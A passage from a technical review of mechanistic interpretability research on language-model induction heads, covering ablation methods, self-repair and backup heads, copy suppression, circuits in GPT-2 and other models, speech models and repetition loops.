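Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress induction heads during training and found it difficult. When they reset the weights of any head whose score exceeded a threshold, the model formed more induction heads than it normally would. When they also reset the optimizer's record of past updates for those heads, training stalled and every head's prefix-matching score rose.

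They also tried adding a penalty for prefix matching to the training loss. At two settings, the penalty lowered prefix-matching scores, but the models still learned to continue repeated random sequences by attending one position away from the usual target. A low score in such a model would not mean that it had stopped copying. To test whether function-vector heads need induction heads first, researchers would have to prevent the copying itself, for example by changing the training data so that copying no longer helps.

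## Backup heads, self-repair and the limits of ablation

Yin and Steinhardt's results show that large models can do few-shot tasks without their most specialised induction heads, but they don't show that those heads normally do nothing. Ablation measures how much a model's performance drops when a head is removed, which can be much less than the head contributes when it is present.

Suppose that a head adds 2 to the logit of the correct next token. If nothing else in the model changed, removing the head would lower that logit by 2. If the logit falls by only 0.5, changes in later components must have restored the other 1.5. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, calculate this amount as

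$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE} = -0.5 - (-2) = 1.5$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, the quantity that direct logit attribution gives for the correct token.

Two explanations fit these numbers. A later head may have started adding 1.5 once the first head was removed. In that case the later head is a backup head, and the first head did contribute 2. Alternatively, a later component may always have subtracted 1.5 in response to the first head, and stopped when that head was removed. In that case the first head's net contribution was only 0.5, and the ablation measured it correctly.

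The formula can also miss compensation. An induction head in the middle of a model may act mainly through later layers. If its direct effect is 0.2 logits but removing it lowers the logit by 1, the formula gives −0.8, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. Some later components may still have compensated, but the larger losses elsewhere would hide this.

### What each kind of ablation changes

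| Ablation | What replaces the head's output | What remains | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Nothing | Can push later layers far from their usual inputs |
| Mean | The head's average output over a set of texts | Whatever the head writes on all those texts | Depends on the choice of texts |
| Resample | The head's output on another text | A realistic output, but for the wrong text | Adds unrelated information and noise |
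| Pattern-preserving | Usually zeros, with all attention patterns fixed | Where the other heads attend | Misses effects on later attention |

Zero ablation tends to shrink the residual stream. Layer normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda tested a last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 100% of these tokens with zero ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 90.66% with resample ablation. For another last-layer head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been helping. They recommend either freezing the normalisation or avoiding zero ablation.

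The effect of mean ablation depends on the texts used for the average. Crosbie and Shutova averaged over sentences from ten genres of written and spoken English, so their average should contain little information about repetition. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* uses an average over repeated sequences, which can still indicate that induction is happening.

"Mean ablation" can also refer to different operations. Bajaj and colleagues set a head's attention *scores* to their mean. If every position gets the same score, the softmax spreads attention evenly and the head writes a blend of the earlier tokens in the current text. In another version, the head's output is replaced with a fixed average from other texts.

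Resample ablation keeps the head's output within its normal range, but a single substitute output can be misleading because one taken from a text about Paris may make the model more likely to predict "Paris". Researchers therefore average over several substitutes.

Pattern-preserving ablation, which Olsson and colleagues used, prevents later heads from compensating by attending somewhere else. MLP layers and layer normalisation can still respond, and later heads may copy different information from the same positions. Comparing the results with those of an ordinary ablation can help locate the compensation. If removing a head lowers the correct token's score by 0.5 logits in an ordinary ablation but by 1.2 with the attention patterns fixed, changes in attention restored a net 0.7 logits in the ordinary ablation.

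### Backup name movers in GPT-2 small

Kevin Wang and colleagues reported backup heads in GPT-2 small in 2022. Given a prompt such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three "name mover" heads, which are part of a larger circuit, copy that name to the output.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how far the logit for the right name exceeds the logit for the other name. This gap is 2.57 in the intact model. Removing all three name movers reduces it by only 0.28, because eight backup name movers compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

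A backup head like this can look unimportant in every test of the intact model. Gong and colleagues therefore measure the effect of removing each head with and without the name movers present, and rank the heads by how much the effect increases without them. In simplified terms, a head whose removal changes the output by 0.1 in the intact model and by 0.8 without the name movers scores 0.7.

This method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, below the 50% expected by chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of these particular heads rather than to damage in general.

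They then removed the name movers while holding the top-ranked heads at their original outputs. The gap between the two names fell sharply, which is strong evidence that the top-ranked heads do much of the repair.

"Backup" describes a head's role on only one task. Rushing and Nanda observed some of these heads moving names in the intact model on more general text. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the main name movers read, the backups started moving names. Both groups may respond to the same signal, with the earlier heads usually acting on it first.

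### The Hydra effect in a 7-billion-parameter model

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a much larger model, with 7 billion parameters, from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about Honus Wagner's sport. They resample-ablated one whole layer at a time, replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts, and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed.

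"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" gives examples in which removing one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the mythological monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the model's top prediction, but in these examples they lowered it less after the attention layer that promoted it was removed.

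For layers in the middle of the model, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, removing a layer that adds 2 to the logit would lower it by only 0.6. When McGrath and colleagues removed layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from the MLP layers. Most of the compensation at that depth therefore fits the second explanation in the opening example, in which a later component stops subtracting.

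Kevin Wang and colleagues suggested that backups develop because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the full explanation. They suggest that training updates may occasionally break components, which would have a similar effect, but they did not test this.

### Layer normalisation and anti-erasure neurons

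Rushing and Nanda tested individual heads for self-repair on ordinary text, in models including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-7B. For each head, they averaged the results over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens, the compensation exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

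Part of this comes from layer normalisation alone. Let $S$ be the final layer normalisation's divisor before the ablation and $S'$ its value afterwards. If no other component responds, the correct token's logit changes by

$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$

Suppose the logit was 20, the head contributed 2 of it, and $S$ is 2% larger than $S'$. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.4 − 2.04 = −1.64 instead of −2, so normalisation has restored 0.36 although no other component has replaced the head's contribution.

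Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation contributes around 30%, but they describe this figure in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair. In the opening example, the first would be 0.6 logits and the second 0.45. They limited the percentages to between 0 and 100 before averaging and treat the result as a rough indication.

Another part of self-repair comes from "erasure" neurons in MLP layers, which lower a logit that an earlier head has raised. When the head is ablated, they lower the logit less, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. A few neurons often account for much of this effect. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases.

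The neurons that compensate for a removed head change from text to text. Rushing and Nanda examined the tokens where this compensation was strongest for one head in Pythia-160M, and no neuron was among the top ten contributors on more than 16% of them. It would therefore be difficult to prevent the compensation by removing a fixed set of neurons along with the head.

### Compensation as a fixed coupling

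Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components already respond in a fixed way to the signal that an ablation removes. In their account, what looks like repair is the same response to a weaker signal, so no component has to switch on after the ablation.

Ahmad and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on judging whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer.

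They varied the core's signal by a "dose" $\lambda$. At 1, a core neuron has its normal value. At −1, it has its value from a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and at 0 it is halfway between the two. They then measured the contribution of later directions, each of which is a single neuron or a similarly small part of a head or MLP layer. Between −1 and 1, the contribution of a direction $r$ roughly follows a straight line:

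$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ does not depend on the core, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is the strength of the coupling. Directions with a negative slope are "counterweights", which oppose the core's signal, and those with a positive slope are "relays", which pass it on.

A counterweight with a constant of 0 and a slope of −1.5 subtracts 1.5 in the intact model. At dose 0 it contributes nothing, so its contribution to the answer rises by 1.5. An experimenter who only removed the core's signal would see 1.5 of self-repair, even though the counterweight's constant and slope had not changed.

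Of 81 later directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Counterweights may make up a smaller share elsewhere, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the contributions at ½ and −½, with a median error of 9% of a direction's range.

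Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. They conclude that what earlier researchers called backup was a coupling already active in the intact model.

The straight line is evidence against backups that switch on abruptly at some threshold, but it is compatible with gradual ones. A direction with a constant of 1.5 and a slope of −1.5 contributes nothing in the intact model and adds 1.5 at dose 0. Ahmad and colleagues would call it a counterweight, but it behaves exactly like a dormant backup. Their disagreement with Gong and colleagues is therefore smaller than it appears, because the law describes how a component responds when the signal weakens, and a component that responds this way can still be a backup.

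Dose also helps explain why different ablations give different results. Suppose a core neuron has a value of 4 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. Replacing its value with 3 gives a dose of 0, which removes the information about truth. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −3, a much stronger "false" signal than the false statement produces. Zero corresponds to other doses for other pairs of statements, so zeroing the neuron can have different effects on different texts.

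In the cases Ahmad and colleagues checked, layer normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation. This doesn't directly contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate, because replacing a neuron's value with one from another statement doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream.

### Do induction heads have backups?

Most of this evidence concerns behaviours other than induction. McGrath and colleagues measured factual recall, and Ahmad and colleagues measured true-or-false answers and name completion. Gong and colleagues' most detailed results are also on name completion, but they ran a broader test on four kinds of mechanism, including induction. In that test, their score agreed in direction with separately measured repair in 11 of 12 cases. This overall result does not show how much repair occurs when induction heads are missing.

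Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for all heads on ordinary text, but they report no separate figure for induction heads. They note anecdotally that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to be self-repaired, perhaps because a model always needs them. This observation deserves some weight because they examined heads in many models. But their measure covers only direct effects, so it could miss compensation for an induction head that acts mainly through later layers.

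The clearest sign of compensation in a large model comes from Kamath and colleagues' "Aunt Sally" example in Claude Haiku 3.5. They needed to intervene on fewer heads when they froze the other heads' attention patterns. But the heads in that example match partly on meaning, so the result may not apply to literal induction.

In GPT-2, the effect of removing induction heads depends strongly on how many are removed. Removing a single head usually hardly changes how repetitive GPT-2 small's text is, but removing several induction heads together changes it noticeably. Wang reports that each of the 25 heads grouped with GPT-2 small's five known induction heads has almost no effect individually, but that removing the whole group does much more damage, which Wang attributes to redundancy.

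Removing five induction heads reduced the ability to copy random tokens by about 61% in GPT-2 small, but by only 4.7% in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large. This could mean that larger models have better backups, but five heads are also a smaller share of the total, making up 3.5% of the heads in GPT-2 small, 1.3% in GPT-2 medium and 0.7% in GPT-2 large. Removing the same percentage of heads from each model would be a fairer comparison.

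Non-additive results like these can occur even if no head changes what it does. Suppose three induction heads each add 3 logits to the correct token, which would otherwise be tied with its one serious competitor. With all three heads, the token leads by 9 logits and has a probability of almost 100%. Removing one head leaves a lead of 6 and a probability of 99.8%. Removing all three leaves a probability of 50%. Each head therefore looks unnecessary when removed alone, even though the three contribute equally and together provide the token's entire lead.

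*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes redundancy of this kind in a small model trained from scratch. Accuracy was about 98% with only the strongest induction head active in the second layer, and also about 98% with every second-layer head active except that one. The paper concludes that the heads' contributions add up, and that the weaker heads together can make up for the loss of the strongest. However, the accuracy figures do not show that any of the weaker heads contributed more after the ablation.

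*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* infers that Llama-3.1-8B can recover from losing some induction heads when a task involves repetition of meaning. However, performance alone can't show whether the model recovered or the task never depended much on those heads.

Changes in later components after an ablation are not enough to show self-repair either. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, ablating GPT-2 small's induction heads made most entropy neurons much less active, but this does not restore the copying lost with those heads.

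Researchers could distinguish backup induction heads from redundant ones by removing a model's top induction heads and scoring the remaining heads again on repeated random tokens. A backup head's direct contribution to the correct logit should grow, and its prefix-matching score might grow too. A redundant head would score about the same as before. Measuring logits instead of accuracy would avoid the ceiling in the three-head example.

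Preliminary evidence suggests that induction heads also compensate for one another during training. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) identified the training samples that most influenced an induction head, then retrained models with those samples removed or repeated. In Pythia-14M, the induction scores of individual heads changed by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. In Pythia-160M, some heads became much weaker while others became stronger, and one head's score fell by 0.26.

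Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may redistribute the work among redundant heads, but they leave detailed study to future work. The altered data could have weakened some heads and strengthened others independently, so the result does not show that one change caused the other. This kind of redistribution would also be slower than self-repair, because other heads can learn to take over during training. In an ablation, the weights stay fixed, so any compensation must happen within a single run.

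## Induction heads as parts of larger circuits

Later heads can read an induction head's output from the residual stream and use it for something other than directly predicting the next token. They can use the fact that the induction head found a match or the position of that match. In the best-studied example, induction heads in GPT-2 small help the model avoid repeating a name.

### The indirect-object circuit on one sentence

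*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "After Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the correct answer is the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56 logits.

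A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. The researchers traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads. The main ones work as follows:

1. At "went", previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 record that the token before it was "John".
2. At the second "John", induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "went", because it followed the first "John". Duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend directly to the first "John".
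3. At the final "to", four "S-inhibition" heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, with S for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy what the heads in step 2 wrote there.
4. Name mover heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 use this information in their queries. It turns their attention away from "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Ordinary induction would predict "went" after the second "John", which doesn't help here. But an induction head finds a match only if "John" has appeared before, so later heads can also use its output to detect that the name is repeated.

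Wang and colleagues found these connections by working backwards from the logits with path patching. They took a head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names and let only selected later components receive it. Patching the values of the S-inhibition heads led them to the heads in step 2, and patching the induction heads' keys at "went" led them to heads 2.2 and 4.11. They found no significant effect from patching the induction heads' queries. The position-based form of induction that Olsson and colleagues suspected in GPT-2 therefore seems to play little part in this circuit.

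### A pointer instead of a token

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from the name "John" or away from the position where "John" first appeared. To separate the two signals, the researchers built sentences that changed one and kept the other, then patched in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from those sentences. Reversing the position signal changed the right name's lead from 3.55 to −0.99. Replacing the repeated name with a random one only reduced it to 2.45. Over all the combinations they tried, the lead was roughly

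$2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$

where each $S$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{tok}$ is 0 for a random name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name itself.

The position signal comes from the induction and duplicate-token heads. Patching these heads from sentences with a different position signal lowered the lead at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching them from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

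The 88% figure covers both kinds of head, so it doesn't show how much the induction heads contribute. In a separate experiment that replaced every head outside the circuit with its average, the right name led by about 3.1 logits. Removing four induction heads lowered this lead to 0.97. Restoring only head 5.5 raised it to 2.12, and restoring only head 6.9 raised it to 1.46. Removing the duplicate-token heads instead lowered the lead to 0.60, so neither group can fully replace the other.

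Heads 5.5 and 6.9 meet both parts of the scoring definition. On repeated random tokens, they rank in the top five heads for prefix-matching score and in the top 20 for raising the correct next token's logit. The other two heads, 5.8 and 5.9, are induction heads mainly by analogy. Wang and colleagues call them "fuzzy" because head 5.8 puts less than a tenth of its attention on "went", and head 5.9 also attends to tokens before the name.

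It is unclear how an induction head writes a position. A head that attends to "went" could copy some of GPT-2's position vector along with the token's identity. The researchers did not test this or check the weights for the induction heads' copying or K-composition.

The circuit is also incomplete. On its own, it reproduces 87% of the model's lead for the right name. But the researchers searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and removing one set left the two up to 3.09 logits apart. All four sets they list include a previous-token head and an induction head, which suggests the full model has other ways to detect a repeated name.

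But the model depends on repetition. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" makes both names repeat, and the model then gives the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. When the added sentence is about John instead, the error rate is 0.4%.

### Copy suppression

Two heads in this circuit, 10.7 and 11.10, work against the right answer. They attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. Callum McDougall and colleagues explained head 10.7 in *Copy Suppression* by studying what it does on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", for example:

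1. Earlier layers start to predict "love" again, because it has already appeared.
2. Head 10.7 attends from "and" to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

An induction head's query matches the current token, but a copy-suppression head's query matches the token that the model is about to predict. In the copy-suppression head's weights, when the query was a predicted token's unembedding vector, 95.72% of vocabulary tokens matched themselves better than any other token. The match was much weaker when the query was the current token's effective embedding. The head's OV circuit then lowers the attended token's logit. For 84.70% of tokens, the token itself is among the ten whose logits fall most.

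To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, the researchers deleted everything else it does. They kept its output only from the 5% of context tokens that the model predicted were most likely to come next, and only the part of that output that lowered each token's own logit. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions.

The figure is better evidence of what the head does than of how it finds the right token. When the researchers recomputed the head's attention using only the direction of the predicted token in the residual stream, they recovered just 25% of the effect, which means the head must also use other information. The deletion test also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so a high score alone does not show that a head performs copy suppression.

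In the indirect-object circuit, the name movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and suppresses it. When researchers remove the name movers, head 10.7 has less to suppress, which explains some of the self-repair. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together account for 39% of that repair and behave like the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues describe. A summary post, *All's Fair in Love and Love*, reports that head 11.10 also suppresses copying on ordinary text, but to a lesser extent.

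Suppressing a correct prediction may protect the model from overconfidence. By the researchers' measure, head 10.7 reduces GPT-2 small's overconfidence, while most other heads increase it. However, the head makes the prediction worse on almost as many tokens as it improves.

Another theory is that such heads develop to correct naive copying by earlier layers. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found a sequence that fits this theory in Pythia models learning the indirect-object task. After 2,000 training steps, Pythia-160M chose the right name only 31.7% of the time, because several heads were already copying the repeated name. The head that later suppresses that name still gave it less than 1% of its attention. Across three model sizes, transplanting the fully trained head's weights into the early model recovered 35 to 68% of the eventual improvement in the right name's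 lead.

The early copying heads are probably not acting as induction heads in this case. In the example sentence, "the" follows the earlier "to", so an induction head at the final "to" would promote "the" rather than either name.

### Heads that match prefixes but copy negatively

Copy suppression may explain why some heads in Anthropic's larger models score well on prefix matching but negatively on copying. If "lamp river" appears in a random sequence and "lamp" appears again, induction heads predict "river". A copy-suppression head in a later layer then attends to the earlier "river", because the model is about to predict it, and lowers the logit for "river".

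The prefix-matching score measures exactly this attention, but the suppressing head does not itself match "lamp" with anything. Earlier heads do the matching, so the suppressing head doesn't need keys that record the previous token. A head can therefore have a high prefix-matching score without using either part of the toy mechanism.

The random-token results fit this explanation. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 suppresses the correct continuation of a repeated random sequence more than any other head, and also has the highest copy-suppression score on the indirect-object task. *Copy Suppression* reports a strong correlation between the two scores in several model families, but it includes only heads with positive values for both, which could make the relationship look stronger than it is.

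There is less evidence for larger models. In GPT-2 medium, the two heads whose weights look most like head 10.7's are among the three most negative on the indirect-object task. The Pythia models contain weaker examples. None of this shows what the heads in Anthropic's models do. One test would be to remove a model's induction heads and check whether the negative heads still attend to "river". If they did, they would be matching prefixes themselves.

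Some researchers call these heads "anti-induction heads", but *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) also uses the term for copying backward, from a token to the one before it.

It is also uncertain how selectively heads suppress copying when a prompt contains a false statement. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) considers the hypothesis that heads favouring factual answers do so by suppressing all copying from the prompt. If so, the same heads should also suppress true statements in the prompt.

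### Choosing between earlier matches

A token often has several earlier continuations, and a basic induction head cannot choose between them. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* tests this with sequences built from fixed chunks. For example, "c" is followed by "a" in the chunk "b c a" but by "b" in the chunk "c b a". In the main test, the researchers made four chunks by ordering the same eight random tokens differently, and repeated each chunk eight times in a shuffled sequence. A harder version groups chunks into larger ones, so the model must also predict which chunk comes next.

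Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters all learned to predict these sequences from the context. Some of their induction heads, which the researchers call adaptive, came to attend mainly to continuations from the right kind of chunk. Others stayed static and attended to the possible continuations whichever kind of chunk they came from. The adaptive heads were in later layers.

As described earlier, removing all the identified induction heads reduced the two smaller models' performance to chance and left the 3-billion-parameter model somewhat above it. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect at any size. These results show that the models need induction heads for the task, but they don't separate the effects of the adaptive heads from those of the static ones. Some other heads attend to the right continuation without qualifying as induction heads, which may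 be why the largest model kept some of its ability.

The adaptive heads seem to get their information from context-matching heads. To find these, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from each head's output whether the current chunk was the same type as the previous one. For several heads, the classifiers were more than 90% accurate.

One of them, head 13.4 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, attends to the previous token. When the researchers removed it, induction head 14.3 in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost its preference for the right chunk. This suggests that head 13.4 passes on more than the identity of the previous token, because losing only that information should have disrupted head 14.3's ability to match the current token instead.

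A previous-token head can copy the identity of more than one token because earlier heads have added information to the position it reads. In "b c a", one head can copy "b" to the position of "c", and a later head can copy both "b" and "c" to the position of "a". A chain of such heads lets an induction head match a longer stretch of text.

In these sequences, two or three matching tokens are often enough to identify a chunk. An adaptive head might therefore work much like head 5.1 in GPT-2 small, which needs at least two matching tokens. The harder sequences require longer matches, but the head could still follow the same rule.

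A test on English is harder to explain this way. One prompt mentions seeing the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, then says the writer liked "San" after seeing the Alamo. Adaptive head 19.3 attends more to "Antonio", while static head 2.3 attends about equally to both continuations. The same preference appeared on average over 32 prompts. But the researchers measured only attention and did not remove the heads, so it is unclear how much the model's answer depends on them.

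All the heads counted as induction heads in this study passed a test that compared their attention on repeated random tokens with an ideal induction pattern. The test did not measure copying, so it confirms only that the heads match prefixes. The damage from removing them suggests that many also help produce the right token.

### Function induction in Gemma-2-9B

The heads that add one to every sum in *Function Induction and Task Generalization* are less clearly induction heads. The paper calls them function induction heads because they work with previous-token heads in a similar way to ordinary induction heads. In a prompt containing "1+1=3", the model has already worked out "2" by the time it reaches "=". At the unexpected "3", previous-token heads attend back to "=" and record the difference between the two answers. At the final "=" of the prompt, the function induction heads attend to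 the earlier answers and write the "add one" rule.

The function induction heads' attention pattern fits prefix matching, since every answer follows an earlier "=". However, the researchers found the link from the previous-token heads to these heads in Gemma-2-9B by patching the function induction heads' *values*, whereas in the toy mechanism the link runs through the keys. The previous-token heads in Gemma-2-9B therefore supply part of what the function induction heads write.

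If the ordinary answer is $x$, head 39.7 raises the logit of $x+1$, while head 32.1 raises the logits of all digits above $x$. In Llama-2-7B, the corresponding heads are in layers 29 to 31 and don't overlap with the function-vector heads that Todd and colleagues found before layer 20.

### Prefix matching on speech

Induction heads can also work on tokens that aren't text. Pouw and colleagues gave SpiritLM written sentences paired with spoken versions, then a new sentence to speak. One example was enough to improve its performance, even if the example and the new sentence had no words in common.

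Setting the top 50 prefix-matching heads to zero made the model much worse at the task, whether the researchers ranked the heads on speech or on text. Removing 50 random heads did little damage. Removing the 25 heads that were only on the speech list did about as much damage as removing all 50 on that list, while removing the 25 that were only on the text list did less. The paper's abstract says removing the top heads eliminates in-context learning completely, but the results section describes a substantial drop.

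A speech token in SpiritLM covers only 25 milliseconds, so matching one means finding an earlier fragment of similar sound, not an earlier word. Slow speech contains more repeated tokens than fast speech, and the model learned the task better from slow examples. Pouw and colleagues suggest that the extra repeats give induction heads more to match, but they did not test this directly or score the heads for copying.

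*Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* examines speech recognisers built from an existing speech encoder and an existing language model. Training adjusts only a small network that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can read, one for every 100 milliseconds of audio.

The researchers propose that the language model treats these vectors as an earlier copy of the transcript. If the audio contains the words "the boat left early" and the model has written "the boat", an induction head at "boat" finds the part of the audio that sounds like "boat", attends to the part after it, and helps the model write "left".

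To test this, the researchers chose the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores on random text and stopped them from attending to the audio. The table shows the word error rate, the number of mistakes as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript. The ranges cover three training runs.

| Language model | Intact | Top 10 heads blocked | Random 10 heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
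| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.3–3.6% | 7.1–8.3% | 3.3–3.6% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 3.8–4.0% | 23.2–53.5% | 4.0–4.2% |
| Ministral 3-3B | 3.0–3.4% | 3.9–5.5% | 3.1–3.4% |

Gemma's performance drops most, but ten heads are about 5% of its total, compared with 1.5% for Llama and 1.2% for Ministral. In all three models, the induction heads' attention to the audio also peaked on the word being written for 64 to 76% of tokens, compared with 45 to 56% for the heads that attended most to the audio overall.

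The attention patterns of these heads fit the induction account well, but the researchers selected the heads by prefix matching alone. The usual copying score wouldn't transfer directly, because the head attends to a vector made from sound instead of a token. One would have to measure whether the head's output raises the logit of the word spoken at the attended position.

The same models contain a head whose removal does far more damage. In Llama, blocking one head's access to the audio raises the error rate to between 45 and 56%, but blocking a second head in the same layer too brings it back down to between 3.8 and 7.2%. The two heads write in nearly opposite directions, so they normally cancel much of each other's output, and blocking only one removes that cancellation. The pair's combined attention to the audio falls mostly on the previous word instead of the one being written, so the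 pair does not follow the induction pattern.

The researchers also tried strengthening the induction heads to help the models cope with background noise. Multiplying the outputs of the top 3% of heads by 1.5 lowered the average error rate on noisy audio from 41.9% to 39.9% in Llama and from 39.6% to 38.5% in Ministral, but raised it from 66.9% to 67.4% in Gemma.

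## Induction heads and repetition loops

Language models sometimes repeat the same text until they reach their length limit. The repeated part, or cycle, can be a word, a sentence or a paragraph. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, count a text as repetitive if the same ten tokens appear three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens.

Induction heads are an obvious candidate cause of repetition loops. As Olsson and colleagues noted, they tend to be good at repeating whole sequences, because each token they copy becomes the next one to match. Each repeat also adds another match to the context, which could make the next repeat more likely.

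### How repeats could reinforce each other

More matches do not always mean more copying, because a head's attention weights sum to one. Suppose a head puts 40% of its attention on the only match and 60% on the first token. With five equally good matches, the ratio of attention on the matches to attention on the first token becomes 2.0 to 0.6, so the matches receive 77% of the total. If the head already puts 95% on a single match, five matches raise that share only to 99%. The feedback is therefore strongest in heads that at first attend weakly to the match.

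Repetition can also strengthen copying by reducing competition between continuations. If "Mr" has been followed by both "Dursley" and "Potter", the two compete, but after several more repeats of "Mr Dursley", most earlier occurrences of "Mr" are followed by "Dursley". Heads that need several matching tokens, such as head 5.1 in GPT-2 small, can also contribute to the copying once a loop is under way.

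The feedback probably differs between heads. Saanum gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from *Richard III* repeated seven times. One induction head in layer 15 attended more to the most recent copy, while another attended about equally to all of them. Earlier copies have less effect on a head that attends mainly to the latest one.

It is well established that repeating a text makes language models more confident that the repetition will continue. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, repeated sentences and other short texts up to 200 times in 11 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. By the end, the median probability of the next token in the loop was above 99.8% in ten of the models. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) found that models' internal states also settle into a cycle. Between the second and sixth repeats, the states at matching points moved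 closer together in 33 of 36 loops in GPT-2 and all 35 in Pythia-160M. Neither study shows that induction heads cause these effects.

### The claim that induction heads take over

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, argued that they are. In their account, induction heads come to dominate the logits during a loop and drown out the other heads. They measure this dominance, which they call toxicity, with a ratio proportional to

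$\frac{\|l_{ind}\|}{\|l_{ind}\| + \|l_{other}\|}$

where $l_{ind}$ is the induction heads' combined contribution to the logits and $l_{other}$ is that of all other heads. They set the threshold for toxicity at 0.65, where the induction heads' contribution is a little under twice as large as the rest.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ratio rose sharply while the model generated 512 tokens of repetitive text, but stayed fairly low on two standard question-answering tests. The entropy of the model's predictions, which measures their uncertainty, also fell faster when the ratio was high.

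However, the repetition prompts asked the model to repeat something. A model following that instruction would be expected to use induction heads heavily, so the result is weak evidence about loops that arise without such an instruction. The ratio also compares only the sizes of the contributions, and a large contribution could lower the repeated token's logit. It omits MLP layers too, where Hiraoka and Inui had already found neurons that promote repetition.

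The paper's proof that dominance makes entropy collapse is circular because it assumes that the model starts with maximum uncertainty and ends with almost all the probability on one token.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues divide each induction head's output at generation step $t$ by $\log(t+c)$, with $c=2$. At step 512 the divisor is about 6.2, which reduces each head's output to 16% of its normal size. By the paper's formula, this would lower a ratio of 0.65 to 0.23. The perplexity of the generated text, a measure of how poorly a model predicts it, rose only from 2.21 to 2.25.

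The evidence that the remedy works is inconsistent. Wang and colleagues write that the rescaled model correctly followed requests for up to 512 repetitions, but their table lists 118.9 for the 512-repetition test. The same table lists 186.7 for dividing by $t$, which they consider a worse method. They also report that $c=1$ is too weak and $c=10$ too strong, yet the two divisors are almost identical by step 512, at 6.24 and 6.26, so any difference must come from the first few dozen steps.

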